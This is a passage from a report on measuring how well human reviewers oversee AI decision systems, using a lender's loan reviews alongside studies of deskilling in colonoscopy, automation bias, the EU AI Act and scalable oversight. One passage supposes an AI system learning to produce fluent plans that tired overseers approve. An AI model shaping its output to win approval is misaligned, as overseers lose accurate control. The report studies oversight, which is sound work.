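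Chance differences between the two groups of applicants make the estimate imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −50 to 150. Even after a year, with 200 errors prevented, the interval would run from about 0 to 400. A blind second review of a few hundred files would give a more precise estimate, provided one trusts the underwriters' judgment.

The lender could also observe some of the missing outcomes by approving a small random share of the applications it would normally refuse. If it approved a hundred overdrafts of £300, it would lose at most £30,000. If 70 of those people repaid, the lender would know that it was turning away many good customers. It should leave out anyone who plainly couldn't afford the debt, so the result wouldn't apply to them.

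Differences between reviewers are a third source of evidence, and Ben-Michael's team cite several studies that use them. If the lender assigns files at random, reviewers see similar applicants, and a lenient reviewer approves some whom a strict one would refuse. If the lenient reviewer approves 120 more loans over a year and has 30 more defaults, about three-quarters of the extra borrowers repaid. This works only if the lenient reviewer would also have approved everyone the strict one did, and with ten reviewers the estimate would be rough.

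### What appeals add

Successful appeals are the easiest evidence of wrong refusals to collect, and the easiest to misread. Suppose the lender refuses 3,000 applicants, 90 appeal and 36 win. The 40% success rate can't be applied to all 3,000 refusals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The 36 wins may leave out other wrong refusals, since many people give up, as Cigna expected its patients to do. Appeals also don't reveal loans that should have been refused, because the people who received them have no reason to appeal.

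The lender can get a fairer figure by choosing 200 refused applicants at random and offering each a free blind second review. The reviewer doesn't see the first decision, and the applicant can supply new information. Appeals are still useful for individual cases, because an applicant may know about a mistake that the file doesn't show.

### Whether reviewers defer more to harsh recommendations

Total error counts can hide a difference between wrong refusals and wrong approvals. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, found such a difference among 1,339 Greek teachers. In their preregistered experiment, each teacher re-marked a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside the exercise showed which answers were right, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 in the harsh version and 2 in the lenient version.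 The experimenters told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI system had. Nothing else differed between those two groups.

When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' new marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.59 points if they thought AI had. The second gap is 0.20 points, or about 14%, larger. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties, Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of similar size.

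Each teacher marked only one exercise, with little at stake. But the task was much easier than most real review, and many teachers still left part of an obvious error in place. A low mark resembles a refused loan, so the lender should check whether its reviewers catch a smaller share of wrong refusals than of wrong approvals. It could also copy the study's design by telling reviewers that a colleague made the recommendation in some test files. If reviewers catch more errors when they think a colleague made the recommendation, they are missing errors because they defer to the system rather than because the files are difficult. Since this misleads reviewers, the lender should do it only in tests and explain it to them afterwards.

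### Fairness between groups

Review can reduce errors overall and still make one group of applicants worse off. This can happen when the system is equally accurate for two groups but the reviewers aren't.

| Group | Applicants | Wrong without review | Corrected | Introduced | Wrong with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8,000 | 320 (4%) | 180 | 100 | 240 (3%) |
| Y | 2,000 | 80 (4%) | 20 | 40 | 100 (5%) |

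The total falls from 400 to 340, so review passes the break-even test. But members of group Y now suffer more wrong decisions than they would have without review, and review has created a gap of two percentage points. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Green and Chen as evidence that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases.

The lender should apply the break-even rule to each group separately. Reviewers were right in 180 of 280 overrides for group X (64%), but in only 20 of 60 for group Y (33%). The 95% confidence interval for group Y is about 23% to 46%, low enough to conclude that review is harming that group. Smaller groups would need several quarters of data. In Dane County, seeing the recommendation had no significant effect on the judge's errors for white or non-white people, or for men or women. But non-white women made up only 8% of the cases, about 150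 people, so we could learn little about them from a trial of that size.

Errors also need to be counted separately by type. If reviewers wrongly approve 40 loan applicants from group X and wrongly refuse 40 from group Y, both groups have the same number of errors, but only applicants from group Y are denied loans they should have received.

Repayment records can mislead here because they cover only approved borrowers. Suppose 4% of approved borrowers in group X default, but only 2% in group Y. The lower rate may mean that reviewers demand more of group Y's members, and refuse some who would have been safer borrowers than the people they approve in group X. Group Y might also contain safer applicants on average, so the lender can't tell from default rates alone which explanation is right. To find out, the lender could remove names and other signs of group membership from a sample of refused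 files in both groups and have senior underwriters decide them again.

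## Measuring what reviewers and organisations learn after decisions

*Post-decision learning* is a lasting improvement in reviewers, the AI system or the procedure, based on what past decisions revealed. Review can improve current decisions without producing this learning. For example, alert reviewers might correct the same misread wage every week for a year while the error keeps recurring.

### Three kinds of learning

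A reviewer learns when she gets better at finding faults. Developers can correct the system so that it stops making a particular mistake, and the organisation can change its rules, training or use of the system. For example, it could make "weekly or monthly?" a compulsory question on the application form. Gaube and colleagues call correcting individual outputs "real-time oversight". They treat changes to the system, task, staff or organisation as a separate layer, "systemic oversight".

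| What improves | What the lender measures |
|---|---|
| Reviewers | Hit rate and false-override rate on repeated tests of equal difficulty, with and without the AI |
| The AI system | Share of confirmed faults that developers correct; time to correction; whether the same fault recurs |
| The organisation | Share of confirmed faults that change a rule, the training or the use of the system; whether reviewers who never met the fault now catch it |

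To make two tests equally difficult, the lender can build a pool of 200 seeded errors, sort them by type of fault, and divide each type at random between test A and test B. Half of the reviewers take A now and B in six months, and the others take them in the opposite order. If B is slightly easier, it will raise half the team's scores at the start and the other half's at the end, so it won't bias the average change.

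The lender also needs to track how well reviewers decide without the system. Suppose a reviewer's hit rate with the system rises from 50% to 55% over a year, while the share of the same kinds of files that she decides correctly alone falls from 60% to 45%. Perhaps new explanations on her screen direct her to the right document. She is catching more errors, but she may make more mistakes when an explanation is missing or wrong.

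When one reviewer discovers a fault, the lender can test whether the organisation has learned from it by planting the same fault in the other nine reviewers' files. If none of them catches it, the organisation will lose that knowledge when the first reviewer leaves.

### From an objection to a recheck

The applicant with the £600 payslip shows which records the lender needs. The dates are invented.

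| Step | What happens | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Objection, 3 March | The reviewer overrides the refusal because £600 is a week's wage | The recommendation, the system's version number, her reason and the documents she had |
| Confirmation, 5 March | An analyst checks the bank statement, agrees with her, and finds that the system treats every wage without a pay period as monthly | A fault number, the verdict (confirmed, rejected or unclear), the evidence and the cause |
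| Search, 10 March | The analyst finds 30 other applicants with the same fault, 18 of whom the lender refused | The affected files, and what the lender did for each applicant |
| Correction, 7 April | Developers make the system ask for a missing pay period | What changed, who approved it, and the version and date from which it applies |
| Recheck, 8 April | A tester reruns all 31 files, plus 100 that the old version got right | The result for every file |
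| Follow-up, July | An analyst reads 300 new applications whose payslips show no pay period | How many had the fault, out of how many that could have had it |

Every record should carry the same fault number, so that someone can trace the new version of the system back to the reviewer's note. Without the search, the lender would treat one applicant fairly and leave 18 others wrongly refused. A correction can cause new mistakes, such as reading some monthly salaries as weekly ones, so the recheck includes files that the old version got right.

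If the analyst finds no misread wages among the 300 new applications, the fault could still affect up to about 1% of such applications. (When something happens in none of *n* cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/*n*.) Counting new overrides for misread wages would be a worse check, because reviewers who hear that developers have fixed a fault may stop looking for it.

The lender can calculate the share of confirmed faults that led to a change and how long the changes took. Suppose it confirms 40 faults in a year and makes a change for 24 of them, or 60%, with a median time of 20 days. That median leaves out the 16 faults that are still open. A more honest figure would be the time it took to deal with half of all 40 faults, which might be 60 days.

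Not every fault justifies a change. If a scanner smudged one payslip, the lender can record its decision to do nothing and the reason. But an analyst can improve the 60% figure by rejecting awkward objections instead of confirming them, so someone outside the team should recheck a sample of the rejections.

### Why experience may teach nothing

A loan reviewer who has decided 20,000 applications may be no better at it than she was after 1,000. If she decides 1,000 a quarter and refuses about 300, she will never learn whether those applicants would have repaid. If 20 of the roughly 700 she approves default over the next two years, the news goes to the collections department, and by then she has decided another 8,000 applications. Even if someone tells her about a default, it may have been the result of bad luck rather than a poor decision.

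A reviewer learns little from her overrides if nobody tells her whether they were right. When she confirms a wrong recommendation, usually nothing happens, so it looks to her as if she was right.

Feedback on overrides alone can teach reviewers to object too rarely. Suppose a reviewer sees 40 wrong recommendations in a quarter. She makes 30 overrides, 20 right and 10 wrong, so she misses 20 errors. If senior underwriters re-decide only the overridden files and send her the results, she learns about all ten wrong overrides and none of her misses. She could reasonably conclude that she should object less often. A random sample of 50 confirmed files would probably contain only one of her misses, so seeded errors are a more practical source of feedback. A reviewer who catches half of 20 seeded errors has ten misses to study, though the lender can't use those errors to test her again.

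### What feedback and training change

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and could change their answers. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth showed how much people still relied on the model.

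When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful model, which had a perfect record, 67% of the time and the unhelpful model, which had always been wrong, 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants received recommendations from an opaque algorithm without explicit feedback, and on the whole they also didn't learn over time.

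These results may be too pessimistic for some of the lender's work. Jones and colleagues tested their questions on other students, who got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against. Earlier studies they cite found that people could adapt to a human adviser without feedback, for instance when the advice was much less accurate than their own guesses. A reviewer who can compare a wage with a payslip gets feedback from the file, but one who has to judge whether someone's business will survive the winter is more like the students.

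The experiments also show a limit to what feedback achieves. People trusted the model highly at first, and their trust fell when they saw it make mistakes. But Jones and colleagues found limited evidence that people were easier to persuade of true claims than of false ones. From feedback, people apparently learned more about how much to trust the model than about how to recognise bad advice. In signal detection terms, that would be a change in criterion rather than in sensitivity.

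If a lender's system is right 96% of the time, and reviewers get the results for 25 random files, the system will have been right on about 24 of them. That gives reviewers little reason to look harder. Feedback on errors they missed is likely to be more useful, especially if it includes the evidence ("the pay period was on page 2 of the bank statement").

Training doesn't always help. Neither He and colleagues' tutorial nor the training for peer reviewers studied in pooled trials produced a significant overall improvement in performance. Practice on errors the lender's own reviewers missed would be closer to the job and may work better, but the lender should test this training before relying on it.

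How a system helps people can also affect what they learn. Nicolas Spatola summarises his own experiments in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026). People relied more over time on AI that gave them direct answers than on AI that supported their deliberation. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, those who had been given direct answers were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the effect was.

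### Losing skill

People can also lose skill. In the four-week study of fake news, they became worse at judging new items without the chatbot. The best-known evidence from professional work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. An *adenoma* is a growth that can turn into cancer, and the *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

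Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compares examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. It leaves out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, when the doctors were getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

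Before they started using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After they started using it, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients were slightly younger and more often male, but adjusting for age and sex left the result much the same (an odds ratio of 0.69, where 1 means no change). The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination barely changed.

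With the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the later patients. A trial run entirely in those months would have shown an improvement over the unaided rate of 22.4%, although the doctors' detection rate had been higher before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the good results of earlier randomised trials. The lender could make the same mistake if it compares aided decisions with the unaided scores of people who have used the system for years. It should measure unaided performance before it introduces a system, or test new reviewers before they start using it.

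### What else could explain the decline

Nobody randomly assigned doctors or centres to start using AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the decline. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres used the free capacity for patients on the waiting list. Tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. Budzyń and colleagues list these problems and also note that detection fell most in the centres that had started with the highest rates. That could partly be regression to the mean, in which unusually high or low results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

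Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, adds two objections in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). New technology often changes workflow, which the study didn't measure. Three months is also a very short time for someone with 27 years' experience to lose a skill, so the doctors may only have changed their habits. That is a reasonable objection to the word "deskilling", but patients are no better off if their doctor has got used to waiting for the AI's marks than if the doctor has forgotten what to look for.

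In a letter about Budzyń and colleagues' study, published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. Van de Sande and colleagues don't think this is harmful in itself, as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

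### Later colonoscopy studies

The closest thing to a replication found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors found such polyps in a significantly higher share of colonoscopies while using AI, but the gain did not last.

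The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Budzyń's doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Their result is also too imprecise to rule out a change. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, so the data are consistent with a rate between roughly 23% and 31% after AI use.

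*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates improved. But as Pedersen and colleagues point out, people also get better with three years of practice, and that could hide a loss caused by the AI. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura also acknowledges that doctors found more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI (1.8% of patients against 0.7%), and thinks unmeasured differences between the patients are the likely reason. He concludes that studies of deskilling differ too much in their periods, populations and methods to settle the question.

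So the lender has reason to check whether its reviewers have lost skill, but not to assume that they have. Regular unaided practice would maintain their skill and measure it. This practice is safer on closed files than on live applications. If reviewers are right 91% of the time alone, a reviewer who decided sixteen live files in a day without the system would make about one more wrong decision than on an ordinary day.

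### Whether supervising AI agents wears people down

Some researchers expect the problem to be worse with AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and ask a person to approve some of them. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". As an agent does more, its users practise the work less and know less about what is happening, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most. The argument goes back to Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation.

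Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of lost skills and reduced vigilance after sustained use of AI, accounts by software developers who feel distant from the code they are supposed to check, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. This evidence makes it plausible that overseers' abilities decline, but a person who thinks less while an AI helps her write an essay hasn't necessarily become worse at catching an agent's mistakes. To show such a decline, researchers would need to follow the same overseers for months and count the planted errors they catch. Mitchell and colleagues call for more research on how these abilities decline in different settings.

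They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it is working, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. This shows that overseeing an agent is harder than using a search engine, but whether people can learn to do it is still an empirical question.

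Mitchell and colleagues describe another risk, a feedback loop that could make a system worse. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions to their output. If a tired overseer approves a plan because it sounds fluent, and the developers count her approval as a success, the system may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve. They present this loop as a possibility and don't claim that anyone has observed it from start to finish.

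The lender may face the same risk if its developers retrain the system on reviewers' final decisions. At a hit rate of 50%, reviewers would confirm 200 wrong recommendations a quarter, and these would enter the training data marked as correct. If most of them concerned applicants with several part-time jobs, retraining would reinforce the system's mistake about those applicants. To check for this, the lender should have senior underwriters re-decide a sample of the training files, especially for the kinds of applicant where reviewers miss the most seeded errors.

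### An improvement that may not be one

Suppose the lender sends its five lowest-scoring reviewers on a training course. In the quarter before the course, they caught 50 of 100 seeded errors, with 20 seeds each. In the quarter after it, they catch 60 of 100. The standard error of the change is

√(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.07,

or 7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 7, which runs from about −4 to +24 points. The reviewers may have improved a great deal, or not at all. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 50% to 60%, the lender would need nearly 400 seeds in each test.

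Even if reviewers really are catching more errors, this may only be because they object more often, so the lender should also check how often they override correct decisions.

Several other things can produce the same ten points without any learning.

Reusing seeds can inflate the catch rate, because reviewers may recognise them. Suppose the second test reuses 20 old seeds among its 100, and the reviewers recognise and catch all 20. If they also catch 40 of the 80 new seeds, their overall catch rate is 60%, although their rate on new seeds is still 50%. The lender should report the catch rate on new seeds separately.

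Reviewers can score higher on a test simply because it contains easier cases. Suppose they catch 70% of misread wages and 30% of debts that the system counted twice. In a test with 50 of each, they would catch 35 + 15 = 50 errors. In a test with 75 misread wages and 25 double-counted debts, they would catch an average of 52.5 + 7.5 = 60.

Staff turnover can change a group's results even when no individual reviewer's performance changes. If a reviewer who caught 4 of her 20 seeds leaves and her replacement catches 14, the group's total rises by ten while everyone else's stays the same. Something similar happened in the Norwegian study, where the less experienced doctors found a polyp in 31.9% of examinations before AI and 36.3% after they had stopped using it. Three of the doctors with the lowest initial rates did very few examinations in the last phase, so the group's figure would have risen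 to 35.8% even if every doctor had kept the same rate. Pedersen and colleagues' statistical model, which allows for differences between doctors, shows almost no change.

**Regression to the mean.** The lender chose these five reviewers because they had scored badly, and some of them will have been unlucky. Suppose all ten reviewers really catch 60% of seeds. With 20 seeds each, the five lowest scorers would average about 52% by chance alone. Their expected average in the next quarter would be 60%, even without a course.

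### Comparison groups

A comparison group can deal with most of these problems. The lender randomly picks five of its ten reviewers to train now, rather than the five lowest scorers, and trains the other five a quarter later. Both groups take the same tests at the same times. Familiar seeds, easier cases and regression to the mean should then affect both groups about equally.

Suppose the trained group rises from 50 to 60 catches out of 100, and the group still waiting for training rises from 50 to 58. The estimated effect of the course is then about two points, because the waiting group gained eight without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between 60 and 58 runs from about −12 to +16 points, so the lender still can't tell whether the course works. With only five people in each group, one exceptional reviewer's score could also determine the result, so running the same trial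 jointly with other lenders would help.

Even if the lender draws lots to decide who takes the course, dropouts and conversations between colleagues can distort the comparison. If reviewers leave between the tests, the lender should compare only those who took both, and report how many left each group. If trained reviewers tell the others to check the pay period, both groups will improve and the course will look useless.

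A correction to the AI system needs a different kind of comparison, because every application goes through the same system. The lender can compare the fault developers corrected with one they haven't touched. If misread wages fall from 40 a quarter to 4 while double-counted debts stay at about 30, the correction probably worked. If both fall by half, the applications may have changed, for example because more employers now print the pay period on their payslips and fewer applicants have debts.

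## Testing whether the measures themselves can be trusted

A comparison group can show that training raised the reviewers' catch rate, but not that the catch rate is a good measure of review. If all the seeded files had reference numbers in the same range, the trained reviewers might have caught them by telling one another about the numbers. The lender needs separate evidence of construct validity, most of which it can collect from its own files.

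### A validation procedure

The first step is to define the quality being measured so precisely that a score could fail to match it. A lender could define it as "comparing the income the system used with the income in the documents, and overriding when the difference would change the decision", since "engagement with the file" is too vague. The lender can then predict that the score should fall if the lender hides the documents from reviewers, and should stay the same if a reviewer's spelling improves.

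Next, the lender checks that repeated measurements agree. It can randomly split each reviewer's 100 seeds into two halves and correlate the two scores across reviewers. Each half has only 50 seeds, so the correlation understates the reliability of the full test. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this: if the halves correlate at 0.54, the full test has a reliability of 2 × 0.54 / (1 + 0.54) = 0.70. Both halves come from the same weeks, so the lender should also compare this quarter's scores with next quarter's on new seeds.

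Different measures of the same quality should agree. A reviewer who catches many seeded errors should also catch many of the system's own errors. The correlation won't reach 1 even if both measures capture the same thing, because chance affects each one. Its maximum is roughly the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, that is √(0.7 × 0.4) = 0.53, so an observed correlation of 0.4 would be high. The two measures should also use different methods. If a reviewer fills in two questionnaires about her own diligence, her answers may agree only because she is confident about everything.

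The fourth check is whether the score predicts faults found later in real work. The lender could rank its reviewers by their catch rate in one quarter and have senior underwriters re-decide 1,000 random files from the next, without knowing anyone's score. Suppose the underwriters find 40 wrong recommendations. The five top scorers handled 20 of these and caught 13, while the other five reviewers handled the remaining 20 and caught 7. The difference is 30 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 60. With four times as many files, the same difference would have an interval of about 15 to 45 points.

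Finally, the lender deliberately weakens review and checks whether the score falls. It does this only on closed files, randomly assigning each seed to be reviewed under normal conditions, with a third of the usual time, or without the payslips. Reviewers can't find a misread wage without the payslips, so the catch rate on those seeds should drop to about the false-override rate, perhaps 2%. If reviewers still catch 30 of 100, they are recognizing the seeds by something other than the evidence.

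This last check is the easiest for a small organisation because it compares conditions instead of people. With 100 seeds in each condition, a fall in the score from 50% to 30% has a confidence interval of about 7 to 33 points, which is enough to show that the score responds. Many common measures would fail this check, including the lender's count of signatures, which would stay at 100% even if reviewers had two seconds for each file.

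### Which checks researchers have published

The table shows where the studies discussed so far provide a check. An empty cell means that none of them does, though other studies may.

| Measure | Repeated measurement agrees | Another measure agrees | Predicts later faults | Falls when review is weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklists and logs | | | | |
| Tests of understanding | | Mixed, for self-ratings | | |
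| Planted errors | Yes, at one airport | Mixed, against covert tests | | Partly |
| Scores for challenges | Moderately, between graders | | | |
| Decisions with and without review | | | Partly, in one court | |

Planted errors have the best record, mainly because of the airport study by Buser and colleagues. The study's covert tests were staged, so they count as a second measure rather than as faults from ordinary work. Airports can hardly use such faults, since real bombs are so rare, but the lender can because its system produces 400 real errors a quarter.

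Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, as one would expect if long sessions wear people down and weaken their review. The Wisconsin bail study compared decisions by what people did after release, so its measure already included later outcomes. But it didn't check whether a judge who did well in one period also did well in the next.

Measures of learning have an extra weakness, because they compare two scores and pick up the noise in both. If two tests each have a reliability of *r* and correlate with each other at *q*, and scores are about equally spread out on both, the reliability of the change between them is

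(*r* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

With *r* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.5, that is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. So a test that ranks reviewers fairly well can be poor at showing which of them improved.

### Luck in individual scores

Suppose all ten reviewers are equally able and each catches half of all errors. If every reviewer gets ten seeds, the chance that a particular one catches three or fewer is

(1 + 10 + 45 + 120) / 1,024 = 17%.

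The numbers on top are the ways of catching none, one, two or three of the ten, out of 1,024 equally likely patterns of hits and misses. On average, 1.7 of the ten reviewers will catch three or fewer and look poor by luck alone, and there is an 85% chance that at least one will. An average of 1.7 will also catch seven or more by luck, and the lender might ask them to train the others.

With 20 seeds each, a particular reviewer has about a 6% chance of catching six or fewer, but there is a 45% chance that at least one reviewer in the team will. With 100 seeds, a particular reviewer has less than a one in 10,000 chance of catching 30 or fewer.

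A second bad quarter is also weaker evidence than it seems. If ten equally able reviewers each get ten seeds a quarter, there is a 26% chance that at least one of them catches three or fewer in both quarters. The lender should judge each reviewer's total across the two quarters, with a threshold that allows for the number of reviewers. With 20 seeds each, the chance that any of them catches four or fewer is about 6%, so a total of four justifies a conversation with the reviewer, but a total of six probably doesn't.

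Courts face a similar problem with even less data. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias. A reviewer who confirmed a wrong refusal may have deferred to the system or made the same mistake independently. Re-enacting the review as an experiment would usually cost too much. A standardised test might help, but they note that psychologists still dispute how well the Implicit Association Test, the best-known test of unconscious bias, predicts behaviour. For now, they expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and records such as timestamps. An expert could say that three minutes was too short to read the file. That evidence is useful, but it doesn't show why the reviewer confirmed the refusal.

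### Behaviour under observation

People tend to take more care when they know someone is checking, and the lender can measure how much more. It tells reviewers that seeds may appear at any time. In randomly chosen weeks it also announces that the current files include a test, although it plants the same number of seeds every week.

Suppose reviewers catch 65 of 100 seeded errors in the announced weeks and 50 of 100 in the others, a difference of 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 29). The 50% rate is the better estimate of ordinary work. The gap suggests that reviewers can already catch more errors than they usually do, so more training may be less useful than more time. If the log shows that they spend 12 minutes on a file in ordinary weeks and 20 in announced ones, the lender should ask whether they could spend 20 minutes on every file with their present caseload.

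Announcements can also lower the catch rate in ordinary weeks, because reviewers may take the absence of a message as permission to relax. The lender should run some months with no weekly announcements and check whether the catch rate in those months is higher than in the ordinary weeks of the experiment.

Anthropic's experiment showed that knowing about a test doesn't guarantee vigilance, so a poor score when reviewers know they are being observed is quite strong evidence of a problem. A good score needs to be confirmed by a test that reviewers don't expect.

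### When a measure becomes a target

Suppose the lender decides that a 4% override rate shows healthy scepticism and makes it a quota. Reviewers could meet it by overriding at random, as Team B did, and nearly double the number of wrong decisions.

An override quota can increase the number of wrong decisions even when everyone tries to meet it honestly. Suppose a lender's AI makes 400 wrong decisions. Without a quota, reviewers make 200 overrides and 134 are right, which leaves 400 − 134 + 66 = 332 wrong decisions. To reach a quota of 400 overrides, they start overriding doubtful decisions that they would previously have confirmed, and 140 of the 400 overrides are right. The lender now has 400 − 140 + 260 = 520 wrong decisions, because the extra 200 overrides corrected six more errors and introduced 194 new ones.

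Reviewers can game other targets too. A target for documents opened encourages them to open documents without reading them, and one for detailed challenges encourages them to cite irrelevant evidence. If the lender rewards only the catch rate, a reviewer's safest strategy is to object to everything that looks slightly odd. Pairing the catch rate with the false-override rate limits this, because a reviewer can't improve both just by objecting more often.

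It also helps to keep one measure that carries no reward or penalty. Suppose the lender ties bonuses to the catch rate on seeds, and that rate rises from 50% to 70% while the hit rate on real errors in the senior underwriters' random sample stays at 50%. Reviewers have most likely become better at recognising seeds.

### Rules that reward overcorrection

A law can create the same kind of one-sided target. Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 of the AI Act is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, and automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. People can also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, in which they trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate.

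Laux and Ruschemeier argue that attention to only one kind of error may encourage the other. A company that supplies an AI system has to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. If overseers follow wrong recommendations, that could count as evidence that the supplier failed, but rejecting correct ones would not. The supplier therefore has an incentive to design the system so that people object too often rather than too rarely, perhaps by putting alarming warnings beside every recommendation. The resulting errors harm the organisation that uses the system rather than the supplier, and applicants may be denied loans that they should have received.

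Laux and Ruschemeier also give a possible defence of the law. Parliament and the member states may have decided to tolerate some human error as long as decision-making power doesn't shift to machines, and objecting too often may serve the aim of reducing risk better than objecting too rarely. Their argument is a prediction about incentives, and they don't report a supplier that has acted as predicted.

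When Team C became more willing to object, it missed fewer errors, which would have improved its score for automation bias, but its wrong decisions nearly doubled. The change is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than five times as much harm as a wrong override. That may be true of some medical or safety decisions, but it is unlikely to be true of every overdraft decision.

Any test for automation bias should therefore include correct recommendations, like the controls among the lender's seeds, and report how often people reject them.

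### When nobody has an agreed right answer

Calculating a hit rate requires someone who can say which recommendations were wrong. People may disagree about whether a recommendation was fair even when they have the same figures. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from earlier work by Langer, Baum and Schlicker. The supplier of a recruitment system promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the most successful group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate of 30% is only 75% of the men's rate of 40%, so the result fails the supplier's standard. The employer may still judge the process fair, and with so few applicants, interviewing one more woman would have made the rates equal.

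The overseer has to protect the candidates' fundamental rights, so the supplier's threshold doesn't bind her. EU discrimination law has relied more on context and judges' intuition than on such statistics. A court could therefore consider an overseer right to ignore the 75% threshold, even if she was wrong by the supplier's standard. Langer and colleagues add in their paper on compliance testing that no system can satisfy several definitions of fairness at once.

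The lender could run a narrower test by planting a disparity in a batch of closed files and recording whether reviewers notice it, describe it correctly and report it to someone with the authority to judge it. This measures detection without assuming that there is only one right verdict. If the lender also wants to score the verdict, it should choose the definition of fairness before it sees the results.

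Experts can disagree about ordinary lending decisions as well. Suppose five senior underwriters each decide the same 100 files. They are unanimous on 60, split four to one on 25, and three to two on 15. Two underwriters chosen at random will agree on all of the unanimous files, 60% of the second group, and 40% of the third, for an average of 60 + 15 + 6 = 81 files. A reviewer who agrees with a randomly chosen underwriter 78% of the time is almost as close to the experts as they are to one another, so it would be misleading to treat her 22% disagreement rate as an error rate.

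The lender can report the reviewer's accuracy on the files where the experts are unanimous separately from her agreement with the panel on the files where they disagree. Dropping the disputed files would simplify the scoring, but it would also remove the cases in which judgement matters most. The lender could not detect a mistake made by the whole panel from either figure.

### Sandwiching experiments

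Testing is harder when the AI system does work that the reviewer couldn't do herself, such as analysing the accounts of a group of forty companies, because her own judgement is then a poor check on the result. Researchers study this situation with *sandwiching*, a design that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The model's ability at the task falls between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts oversee the model and try to reach the right answer without expert help. The experts then score the result, either directly or through an answer key they wrote.

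Suppose trainee underwriters decide 60% of complicated business loans correctly by themselves, the AI system 75%, and senior underwriters 95%. Trainees who can question the system reach 80%. Their oversight has closed

(80 − 75) / (95 − 75) = 25%

of the gap between the system and the experts. Measured from the trainees' own 60%, the gain would look much larger, but most of it comes from having the system at all.

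In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues found that people who answered difficult questions with help from an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than either the chatbot or people working alone. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two copies of a model argue for opposing answers to questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

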